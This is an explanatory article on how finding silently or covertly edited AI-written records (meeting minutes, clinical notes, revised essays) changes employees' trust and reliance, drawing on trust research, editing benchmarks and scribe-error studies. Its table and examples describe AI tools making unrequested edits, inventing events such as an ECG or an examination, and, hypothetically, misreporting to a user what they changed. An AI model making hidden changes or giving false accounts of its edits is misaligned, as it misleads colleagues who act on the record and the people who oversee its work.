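# How discovering edited records changes employees' trust in AI tools

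## What trust, reliance and an edited record mean

In many workplaces, AI tools now draft minutes, summarise calls, fill in case notes and update shared documents. People who were not at the meeting or on the call act on these records. An employee who finds that a tool has got a record wrong, or changed it without notice, has to decide how much to trust its other records and whether to keep using it. Researchers in automation, organisational trust and human-computer interaction have each studied parts of that decision. No published field study seems to have measured employees' reliance on a tool before and after they discovered covert edits, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments and workplace cases.

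In an invented example, Ruth works for a housing charity where an AI tool transcribes her team's weekly meeting, writes the minutes and keeps updating them in a shared folder as people finish their tasks. In March the team discusses moving its tenants' files to a new computer system in June. Ruth objects because a trial transfer lost some phone numbers, and that evening's minutes record her objection correctly. In May she opens the same page and reads, "Ruth agreed to the June date, subject to a further trial." Nobody has told her of a change. Owen, who joined the team in April, has read the same page and already booked the contractors.

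The minutes are a record, meaning a stored account of what people said, did or decided, which others later use without having been there. Owen has only the minutes, so he can't check them against his own memory as Ruth can.

Ruth's charity is an AI-mediated organisation, one in which AI tools write, summarise, route or update much of what members read about each other's work. It is hard to say how many workplaces fit that description, but tools of this kind are common. As of August 2026, 49% of US employees said their organisation had integrated AI, according to the polling company Gallup. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, which draws on Gallup's second-quarter figures, reports that 51% of employees who used AI in their own jobs used it for writing and editing. That category covers far more than records. In a July 2026 survey closer to Ruth's case, reported by the US broadcaster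 KEYT, 33.4% of 500 employed US adults said an AI notetaker had been present in their work meetings. A law firm commissioned that survey and the sample is small, so the result supports no more than a rough estimate of a third.

### Four kinds of change to a record

Records change frequently, often for good reasons. Trust depends on whether anyone approved the change and whether a later reader can see that it happened.

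| Kind of change | What it would look like in Ruth's minutes | Silent edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Marked and approved | The tool proposes the new sentence, the chair accepts it, and the page shows the old wording, the date and the chair's name | No |
| Approved but unmarked | The chair asks for shorter minutes, reads the new version and accepts it; the page shows only the new text | Yes |
| Unrequested and unmarked | The chair asks the tool to tick off a finished task; the tool also rewrites the paragraph about June | Yes |
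| Concealed | The tool rewrites the paragraph, and when Ruth asks what changed, its reply lists only the finished task | Yes |

A silent edit is a change to a record that isn't marked as one, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. A concealed edit is a silent edit that someone or something also hides, denies or misreports. For example, if an AI tool silently edits a page by accident and a manager then deletes the earlier versions, the manager has concealed the edit.

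Ruth cannot tell from the page whether a silent edit was an approved summary, an accident or a cover-up, because all three leave the same sentence. To tell them apart, she needs other evidence, such as the earlier version, the chair's recollection or the tool's log. If the tool had misreported Ruth on the first evening, the minutes would contain an error but no edit. A change that shows only in a document's version history is a borderline case. Many document systems keep such a history, but Owen has no reason to open it, so for him the change is effectively unmarked.

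### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

After her discovery, Ruth may trust the tool less and use it less, but either change can happen without the other. The standard account of this distinction is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does. The review connects the two through a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Because trust comes early in this sequence, many other factors can affect whether a person relies on the system. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, yet lack the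 time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

Ruth could trust the tool less and still rely on it as much as before. She knows it misreported her, but her manager works from its minutes and no others exist, so she still takes her tasks from them. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes the same thing between people, with employees cooperating with colleagues they distrust when outside controls or a lack of alternatives lead them to. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts her adviser but still decides that following the advice is her best option.

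Reliance can also change without any change in trust. Suppose the charity puts the AI minutes behind a slow login and a colleague starts circulating handwritten notes. Ruth will open the AI minutes less often, though her opinion of the tool hasn't changed.

How closely trust and reliance are related depends partly on how they are measured. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at r = 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants were weighing AI advice alongside explanations and evidence, and no records had been tampered with. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which employees report that they have "lost trust" in a tool, because whether they keep using it may depend mostly on other factors.

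### Ability, benevolence and integrity

People trust for different reasons, and a discovery can damage one reason and leave the others standing. Mayer and colleagues distinguish three grounds:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets the other party do well in a particular domain. A tool may transcribe speech almost perfectly and be poor at judging who agreed to what.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it.
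- Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party holds to principles she finds acceptable. Past consistency counts here, and so does the match between words and actions.

Each can vary independently of the others. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish all of them from predictability. Their example is a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict his reaction, so nobody wants to tell him anything. A minutes tool that softened every objection into agreement would be predictable in the same way. Ruth could allow for the softening when she read the minutes, but she would not leave the tool to record her next objection.

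Whether a minutes tool can have benevolence or integrity is debatable. Mayer and colleagues define trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party, and they apply this definition only to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. On a strict reading, the tool can have only ability, and Ruth's doubts about motives and principles can apply only to the vendor who designed it, the manager who chose it and the chair who approved its text. But Lee and See cite many studies in which people respond socially to technology, much as they would to a human collaborator. The restriction also depends on what the truster perceives, so if Ruth feels that the tool lied to her, her trust will probably change as if the tool had integrity.

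### Doubting, checking and acting

Someone who reads a line in the minutes can doubt it and check it before acting on it, but many experiments skip these two steps. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false answers from an organisation's AI systems, separates scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, though the attempt can fail. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

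Any of these can occur without the others. Owen might wonder about the June date, check the meeting's agenda, find nothing there about an objection and book the contractors anyway. He would have been sceptical and tried to verify the date, but still relied on a false line. A colleague who dislikes AI might ignore the minutes without checking them, and so reject the true lines along with the false ones. An experiment that recorded only Owen's decision would give him the same score whether he had doubted the date and checked the agenda or booked the contractors on first reading.

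That gap is common in the literature. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table, nearly all measure reliance, while six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Researchers often infer from a change in reliance that people have become more sceptical, without asking them or observing whether they verify the output.

The review also separates two sources of doubt. Readers can doubt a sentence because it looks implausible or clashes with what they already know, or because they know that a whole category of content, such as figures or citations, tends to contain errors. The altered sentence about Ruth is fluent and plausible, so nothing in it would alert Owen, while Ruth noticed the change because she remembered the meeting. Someone in Owen's position needs the second kind of doubt, which comes from knowing that minutes tools can misreport who agreed to what, and he also needs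 something to check the minutes against.

### Appropriate reliance and how to measure it

Appropriate reliance means acting on a tool's output when it is right, and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. People can over-rely on a tool by accepting wrong output or under-rely on it by rejecting right output, so less reliance is not automatically better. Lee and See give older examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err even when it does better than the alternative, can lead to under-reliance.

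The obvious measure is to count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this count mixes judgement with coincidence. If a person would have given the same answer anyway, her agreement with the AI shows nothing about whether she can tell good advice from bad. So they have each person answer first, then show her the AI's answer, then let her revise. They leave out the cases in which her first answer and the AI's agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

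- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she keeps her answer.

Suppose Ruth sorts 40 repair requests into urgent and not urgent with an AI adviser. Her first answer matches the AI's on 20 of them. On the other 20, the AI is right 12 times and Ruth is right 8 times. The table shows how she handles those 20 disagreements before she finds out that the tool makes mistakes, and two ways she might respond afterwards.

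| | Switches to the AI's right answer (12 cases) | Keeps her own right answer (8 cases) | Follows the AI | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 9 (RAIR 0.75) | 2 (RSR 0.25) | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| After: wary of everything | 3 (RAIR 0.25) | 6 (RSR 0.75) | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| After: wary where the tool is weak | 9 (RAIR 0.75) | 6 (RSR 0.75) | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

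General wariness cuts Ruth's reliance on the AI by two thirds and leaves her with more wrong answers than before, because she now relies on it too little rather than too much. Targeted wariness cuts her reliance much less and improves her accuracy a good deal. On these 20 cases, Ruth alone would have got 8 right and the AI alone 12. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, and only targeted wariness meets that standard.

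In their own experiment, about 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that the researchers had selected to be wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the advice had an RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%, so they mostly erred by relying too little on the advice. Those who also saw which words had driven the AI's answer had an RAIR of about 39%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly changed. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed any effect of the explanations.

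The ratios work well for Ruth when she sorts repair requests, but mostly not for Owen when he reads minutes, because he has no first answer. He was not at the March meeting, so he can only guess from Ruth's character what she said there. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes in its definition of reliance that a person can make her own prediction about each case, and calls reliance hard to conceive of otherwise. Owen is closer to the people whom Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, describe as epistemically dependent, who receive guidance they often lack the knowledge to verify. He may not even notice that he is relying on anything, because minutes are presented as a record of what happened rather than as advice to accept or refuse.

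This limits how far the experimental findings apply here. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of which had people answer before seeing the AI's advice. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, often crowd workers, rather than people doing their own jobs. Raees and Papangelis add that few studies track reliance over time, which would be necessary to see the effect of discovering an edited record. These results probably apply more to Ruth, who can compare the record with her own memory, than to Owen.

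The older count is cruder but suits readers like Owen better, because it requires knowing only what is true and what the reader finally did. A researcher could plant a few false lines in a set of minutes, keep a recording as the reference, and count how many false lines readers act on, how many true lines they reject, and how often they open the recording before deciding. The last count matters most for Owen, because he can protect himself against a plausible false line only by checking it.

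## How AI tools change records without saying so

Nobody seems to have counted silent edits in the live records of an ordinary workplace. Researchers have instead run tests that compare the original with what the tool returns. In these tests, the tools alter content often enough that a regular user probably has some damaged records, although the rates depend heavily on the task and on what the researchers count as an error.

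### Twenty edits in a row

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured what happens when someone gives a document to a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) for a long series of edits without checking it between them. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 test cases covering 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and Python code. Each case starts from a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and comes with 5 to 10 editing tasks and some related files that the model doesn't need.

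Scoring an edit usually requires a correct answer to compare it with. Laban and colleagues get round this by pairing every edit with its reverse. One of their cases, the ledger of a non-profit organisation, works like this:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them back into one ledger in date order.
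3. A program compares the result with the original ledger. A perfect editor would score 100%.
4. The next pair of edits starts from the returned ledger, including any damage.

Ten of these round trips make 20 edits. The comparison program breaks each document into parts and weights them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't lower it at all. A score of 75% therefore means the document has lost a quarter of its weighted content, not that one word in four is wrong.

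Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table gives the average scores of five of them and how often a run included at least one "critical failure", meaning a single round trip that lowered the document's score by 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
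| Claude 4.6 Opus (Anthropic) | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 5 (OpenAI) | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o (OpenAI) | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

The top three models, which were frontier models (the most capable available) when the researchers ran the test, lost about 25% of the content on average, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. Results varied widely by type of document. Python code was the only domain in which most models scored 98% or more after 20 edits, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 domains. The models generally did worse on natural language than on code, which is a concern for records such as minutes and case notes.

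Most round trips leave a document almost intact, but a few take off 10 to 30 points or more at once. These critical failures account for about 80% of all the loss, so individual documents don't decline as steadily as the averages suggest. Only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, but the figure was 38.1% by the tenth. An employee who tried the model on a couple of edits and checked them carefully would probably find nothing seriously wrong, and might reasonably stop checking.

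Stronger models also leave damage that is harder to see. Weaker models mostly drop content, and a reader may notice a missing paragraph or a shortened list. Frontier models mostly keep the right number of items but get some of them wrong. Laban and colleagues call the damage silent. Their score compares only the files, not anything a model wrote alongside them, so it can't show whether a model concealed an edit by misreporting its work.

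Long documents and irrelevant files, both common in office work, made the losses larger. With GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens kept 91.4% of their content after 20 edits, while documents of about 10,000 tokens kept 59.9%. Removing the irrelevant files raised the final scores of four models by roughly 2 to 8 points. Four models lost a further 6 points on average when the researchers gave them basic tools for running code and changing part of a file, though one might expect this to do less damage than retyping the whole text.

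### From the benchmark to an office

In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft's research team responds to some of the reactions to the paper. The team describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long editing jobs with little human checking, not a measure of a model's overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits, matching the range of the five best models in the original results, and at less than 1% for Python. They also say that the paper's simple tool set-up does not represent commercial systems, which can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised software. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for how much these safeguards help.

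The charity's minutes tool from the earlier example has an easier job in some ways, because ticking off a finished task is a local change to a short page. Laban and colleagues found local changes much easier for models than reorganising a whole document. However, a tool that updates the same page every week will pass 20 edits in under five months. If it regenerates the page each time, each update could alter a sentence nobody asked it to change.

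The 25% figure will also go out of date quickly. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, a model 16 months newer. No DELEGATE-52 scores appear to be public for models released since the paper, so the 25% figure applies to the models of early 2026 and may overstate the losses with current ones.

*TeXFix-Bench* (August 2026) tested seven models on repairing documents with faults in their source code, the marked-up text that typesetting software turns into a finished page. Between 13.6% and 18.5% of the repairs that got the software running again also materially altered the document's text. The models ranked differently on how often they got the software to run than on how well they restored the text. A person who asked for such a repair and saw the page appear would have good reason to think the job was done.

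### Clinical notes from three AI scribes

A record can also be wrong from its first draft, and a later reader can't tell that error from a silent edit. The best recent evidence on such errors concerns AI scribes, which turn a medical consultation into a draft clinical note.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. No real patients took part. UK clinicians held 57 of the consultations with actors, 45 came from a US research collection, and the team wrote the other 40.

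An AI model compared every note with its transcript twelve times to find errors. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then read the full note and transcript for each of these, with instructions to reject the claimed error if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes could report the same mistake, so the 618 findings correspond to about 265 distinct errors. Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked separate random samples without knowing which items had passed. One upheld 20 of 21 findings, and the other upheld 12 of 12.

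Some of the errors turned a plan or a passing remark into a completed event:

- An ECG (a heart tracing) was still to be arranged with reception. The note recorded it as performed in clinic that day.
- A clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed two issued prescriptions.
- A clinician on the telephone said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note contained a physical examination describing the rash.
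- A clinician proposed a thumb splint and took it back in the next breath in favour of a wrist brace. The note said that the splint had gone on.

A colleague who reads that the ECG has been done may never book it. The products also filled gaps instead of marking them. When a patient's name was inaudible on one recording, the note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

The headline rate includes invented identities and dates. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, and many workplaces would supply a name and date automatically. Without these errors, the rate falls to 24.8%. A larger uncertainty is what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had one of the two reviewing models rejudge the candidate errors in 115 of the notes, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It accepted 79.0% of the candidates, up from 9.3%. About 28% of the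 notes had at least one error under the full strict procedure, compared with about 97% under the lenient one. The researchers don't claim that either is the true rate. An employer who reads that a tool has a "3% error rate" should ask how strictly errors were counted.

These figures also describe drafts, which a clinician is supposed to read and sign before anyone relies on them. The census didn't measure how many errors clinicians catch at that stage. If they catch most, the records that colleagues use will have far fewer errors than the drafts.

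### Asking a tool only to tidy the text

An employee who asks a tool to correct the grammar of a case note probably expects the meaning to stay the same. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested that expectation on 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to three models with five instructions, including to revise the essay generally, to make minimal edits, and to correct the grammar without changing the content. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

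One of their measures places texts in a mathematical space where those with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make only minimal edits.

Another measure compares how often each word appears before and after revision, with 0 meaning no change. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476 for a general revision, and GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students. When told to make minimal edits, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

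An edit can change many words and keep the meaning, so those counts don't show whether the meaning changed. The individual examples are more troubling. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". It reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed, and added a clause about reaping the advantages of the technology.

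The expert's comments probably explain some of the change, but not all of it. The models could see these comments, which asked for changes of content as well as wording, so a model told to fix only the grammar had mixed instructions if it also read a request for better evidence. But Abdulhai and colleagues also ran revisions without the comments, and the shifts in emotional language were larger. The essays also differ greatly from workplace records, because they are arguments whose writers had asked for help improving them.

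The shared direction of the changes matters more to an organisation than their size. Random errors would strengthen some objections and weaken others, but in the examples from the essays, the edits moved towards a neutral or favourable view of self-driving cars. A minutes tool with a similar tendency could turn reservations into agreement, as happened to Ruth's objection, at one meeting after another. Nobody seems to have tested this on minutes.

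### Writers accept versions that distort their views

The usual safeguard against all of this is to have the author read the text before it goes out. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested this safeguard under conditions that should favour the author. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults gave their opinions on three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of three AI models then wrote another paragraph from one of those inputs, and the participant had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

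Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of those changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own. Just over half of those who did said one reason was that it reflected their opinion better.

About 10,000 readers who didn't know that AI was involved rated the paragraphs, excluding cases in which the writer had preferred their own text. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than their own versions did. The distortion was largest when the model had only the writer's rating or list of reasons to work from. It was smaller, but still present, when the model was asked to rewrite or improve the full paragraph. Most writers said that they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

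The researchers then tried warning people. Another 669 writers went through the same procedure, but some had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing and again before choosing a version. One message said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Without any warning, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the AI's version in 57.8% of cases. None of the warnings reliably changed either rate.

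Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the preference. Writers may knowingly accept some distortion in exchange for clearer prose. Or they may believe the warning in general but not see which sentence it applies to, since it described a tendency and didn't point to specific words. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Interfaces that show each change might help writers who don't see the distortion, but not those who knowingly accept it.

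Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce extremity either. A more elaborate method generated several versions and chose the one that a trained model predicted would distort the position least. It cut the effect by 54.6%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%. The chosen versions had less of the clarity and confidence that writers had liked. A vendor that judges its product by how often users accept its text would therefore have little reason to adopt this method.

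These were political opinions, written by paid volunteers who had little at stake, using models from 2025. Someone whose job depends on a case note may read it more carefully. In other respects, the volunteers had an easier task than most employees, because they had just written down their own views, knew which paragraph the AI had produced, and had been asked to check it.

### Why employees miss these edits

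AI tools seldom produce the kind of poor writing that would prompt a reader to look again. In a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 802 readers each received 20p in four separate rounds and decided how much to pass to the author of a paragraph. They were told that the money would be tripled and that the author could send some back, so a larger payment indicated more trust. Readers passed on 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers than to unassisted ones. The difference was 0.58p where the AI had distorted the impression of the writer only slightly, and 2.49p where it had distorted it a lot. Readers had no way of knowing about the distortion, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do after finding out.

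Software checks can also give false reassurance, because they catch damaged formatting far more easily than changed facts. The typesetting programs in *TeXFix-Bench* reported no errors on documents with altered text, since they check whether the code works and have no access to what the author meant. Similarly, a scribe's note with an invented examination still has every heading that a clinical note should have.

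The original is often missing or out of sight. Each edit in DELEGATE-52 starts from the latest version only, so if the model gets a figure wrong, every later edit starts from the wrong figure. The same happens in an office when a tool updates a shared page and people open only the current text. For minutes and consultations, the original is a conversation, and unless someone recorded it, there may be nothing to compare the page with.

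That leaves people's memories, which helped Ruth but can't help Owen. The clinician who signs a scribe's note was in the consultation, but after a full day of appointments they may not remember whether they chose the splint or the brace. A doctor who has never met the patient and opens the note a year later has no reason to doubt it.

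## What one discovered edit is evidence of

When Ruth opens the minutes in May and reads that she agreed to the June date, she learns that one sentence is false. That is also evidence about the tool, which keeps dozens of other pages she has never checked against another source. Experiments can measure how far people's trust falls after such a discovery, but whether Ruth is overreacting depends on how far the evidence justifies lowering her trust.

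### A false line and an unreliable source

Most everyday conclusions are defeasible, which means they are reasonable on the evidence so far but further information could overturn them. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be true. In one example, an ornithologist called Herbert tells someone that not all swans are white. Then Simon, whom the listener considers very reliable, warns that Herbert is incompetent. The warning removes the listener's reason for believing Herbert, but it isn't evidence that Herbert is wrong, since even an incompetent ornithologist could be right about swans.

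Ruth's memory of the March meeting is a rebutting defeater for the sentence about June, because it gives her reason to think the sentence is false. Suppose the same page also says that a boiler in one of the charity's houses needs replacing, and Ruth doesn't remember that item. The altered sentence is only an undercutting defeater for the boiler line. It gives her a reason to stop accepting the line automatically, but no reason to think the boiler works. If she cancels the replacement, she has treated the altered sentence as a rebutting defeater. She would make the opposite mistake if she corrected the sentence about June and went on trusting the rest of the page as before.

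Ruth could also be wrong about the meeting. Pollock imagines people in a windowless room who hear from one reliable person that it is raining and from another that it isn't. He argues that, without other evidence, they should form no belief about the weather. Ruth is in a similar position if her memory is her only evidence against the page. The March wording in the page's version history would support her memory, because it shows that the sentence changed after the meeting. But the chair might then produce an email from April in which Ruth accepted June, and explain that he asked the tool to add it. The change would still be unmarked, but it would be much weaker evidence of a faulty tool. She should ask him before she concludes anything about the tool.

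A silent edit casts doubt on more of the record than a first-draft error does. Pollock points out that people constantly assume things stay as they were. Someone comparing two clock towers, for example, reads one and assumes it hasn't jumped while they look at the other. Readers of stored records make the same assumption over months. If the tool had misheard Ruth in March, she could have corrected the draft and considered the page settled. Once she knows that it rewrites pages later, she can't treat a page she checked in March as still checked in May, because any update since then may have changed it.

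### Otto's notebook

Discovering an edit is hardest on people who have only the record to rely on. Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine such a person in *The extended mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory works normally, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, so he believes the museum is there and walks to the wrong street.

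In a variant of the story, Otto writes the address correctly, and somebody later changes it to 51st Street without his noticing. If Clark and Chalmers are right, that person has changed one of Otto's beliefs without giving him any reason to change his mind. Critics reply that a notebook isn't part of anyone's mind, but even if they are right, Otto still goes to the wrong street.

When Otto finds no museum at the address in his notebook, he has evidence that the entry is false (a rebutting defeater). What he should conclude about the rest of the notebook depends on how the error got in. If he made a slip, as Twin Otto did, he has learned only that he makes slips. Clark and Chalmers don't think an occasional malfunction disqualifies a notebook, since biological memory fails too. If somebody altered the entry, every entry that person could have reached is in doubt, however carefully Otto wrote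 it. Otto can't tell from the wrong address which of these happened. Unfamiliar handwriting would be a clue, but a minutes tool shows its original text and later changes in the same typeface.

*Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later defence of the argument, lists the conditions under which a resource like the notebook counts as part of someone's memory. It must be reliably available and easy to consult, and the person must accept its contents more or less automatically, without the scrutiny people give to each other's opinions. If Otto knows about the tampering, he can no longer accept the entries automatically, but he'll still carry the notebook because he has no other memory to use. Owen is in much the same position once Ruth tells him about the altered sentence.

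### Trust that stops people checking

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, treats this automatic acceptance as a distinct form of trust. Someone who trusts a source in this way tends to accept what it provides without asking whether it is right, and resists small doubts about it. For example, Nguyen and his spouse keep a shopping list in a shared online document, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it. He notes that this also lets Google, whose software stores the list, influence what they buy by adding or deleting items. He considers such trust risky but necessary, because nobody has time to question everything.

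On this account, one edit needn't end Ruth's trust, because only strong reasons end trust of this kind. Someone who relies on a friend for film trivia, for example, can find that the friend was wrong about one film's cast and still accept the friend's other answers.

A walker who never thinks about the pavement will still notice when he trips, so a year without a stumble is good evidence that the pavement is sound. But a silent edit to the minutes usually has no noticeable effect at the time. If Ruth has gone a year without questioning the minutes, the lack of problems may show only that she wasn't looking. One discovered edit is therefore a stronger reason to start questioning the minutes than one uneven paving stone is to start questioning the pavement, and perhaps strong enough to end trust in Nguyen's sense.

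A person can lose this sort of trust without changing their estimate of the risk. After another driver hit his car head-on, Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver and depended on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer put them out of his mind. He also describes a neutral state between trust and distrust. On an ordinary hiking path, he doesn't examine every step, but he is ready to look down if the ground gets bumpy. Ruth could read the minutes this way, and how often she should check them depends on how likely she thinks an edit is.

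### Counting records that nobody checked

A simple way to estimate this is to keep a score of successes and failures. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model of this kind to predict how a person's trust in a robot changes from task to task. It uses the Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, which has two parameters, a and b. Successes add to a, failures add to b, and on a scale from 0 to 1:

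expected trust = a / (a + b)

In the simplest version, a and b both start at 1 and every result adds 1, so trust starts at 0.5. For someone with no initial idea how reliable the tool is, the score is also a sensible estimate of how often the tool gets a record right.

Suppose the charity's tool has produced 50 records and Ruth has found that one was edited. Her score depends on how she counts the other 49.

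| What Ruth counts | a | b | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery: all 50 records as successes | 51 | 1 | 0.98 |
| After: one failure, and the other 49 as successes | 50 | 2 | 0.96 |
| After: only the five records that anyone checked, four of them sound | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |

The failure lowers her score by only 0.02. The other 0.25 comes from removing 45 records she had counted as successes although nobody had checked them. Until May she could assume that she would notice a change or hear about one. Now she knows the tool can alter a record without anyone noticing, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a record is intact. An obvious failure, such as a page that won't load, wouldn't have this effect, because she would already know about any others.

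Part of the fall therefore corrects an earlier mistake. If Ruth had counted only checked records from the start, she would have gone from 0.83 to 0.71.

The full model gives successes and failures separate weights, because a failure usually changes people's trust more. In one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, a failure counts 2.5 times as much as a success, which would reduce Ruth's 0.71 to 0.59. But they chose the weights to describe how people respond, which may not be how people should respond. The model doesn't fit everyone either. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) sorted 130 participants by how their trust changed, and 91 followed roughly this pattern.

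Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people working with simulated drones. It assumes that a machine's ability stays constant and that its user learns the result straight after each task. But a software update can change the machine's ability, and silent edits keep the user from learning the result straight away. In one of their own examples, which is closer to Ruth's case, a home robot fails to update a calendar after a doctor moves an appointment, and its owner discovers the error on arriving at the surgery. Owen may learn nothing until the contractors arrive, and many altered records will never come to light even in this way.

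### What kind of tool makes such an edit

The score counts each failure as one more mark against the tool. A discovered edit can count for more if it suggests that something is seriously wrong with the tool. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much more.

The following numbers are invented. Ruth thinks there is a 95% chance that the tool is ordinary and silently edits 0.5% of records, and a 5% chance that it is faulty, perhaps because of a bad setting, and silently edits 20%. She picks one record at random, compares it with a recording and finds an edit.

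1. The chance that the tool is faulty and the record edited was 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01.
2. The chance that the tool is ordinary and the record edited was 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00475.
3. Together these give 0.01475, so before she looked, the chance of an edit was about 1.5%.
4. The faulty tool accounts for 0.01 of that 0.01475, or 68%.

Finding one edited record has raised the probability that the tool is faulty from 5% to 68%, because a faulty tool is 40 times as likely as an ordinary one to have edited the record that she picked. The chance that the next record has been edited is now about 13.7% (68% of 20% plus 32% of 0.5%).

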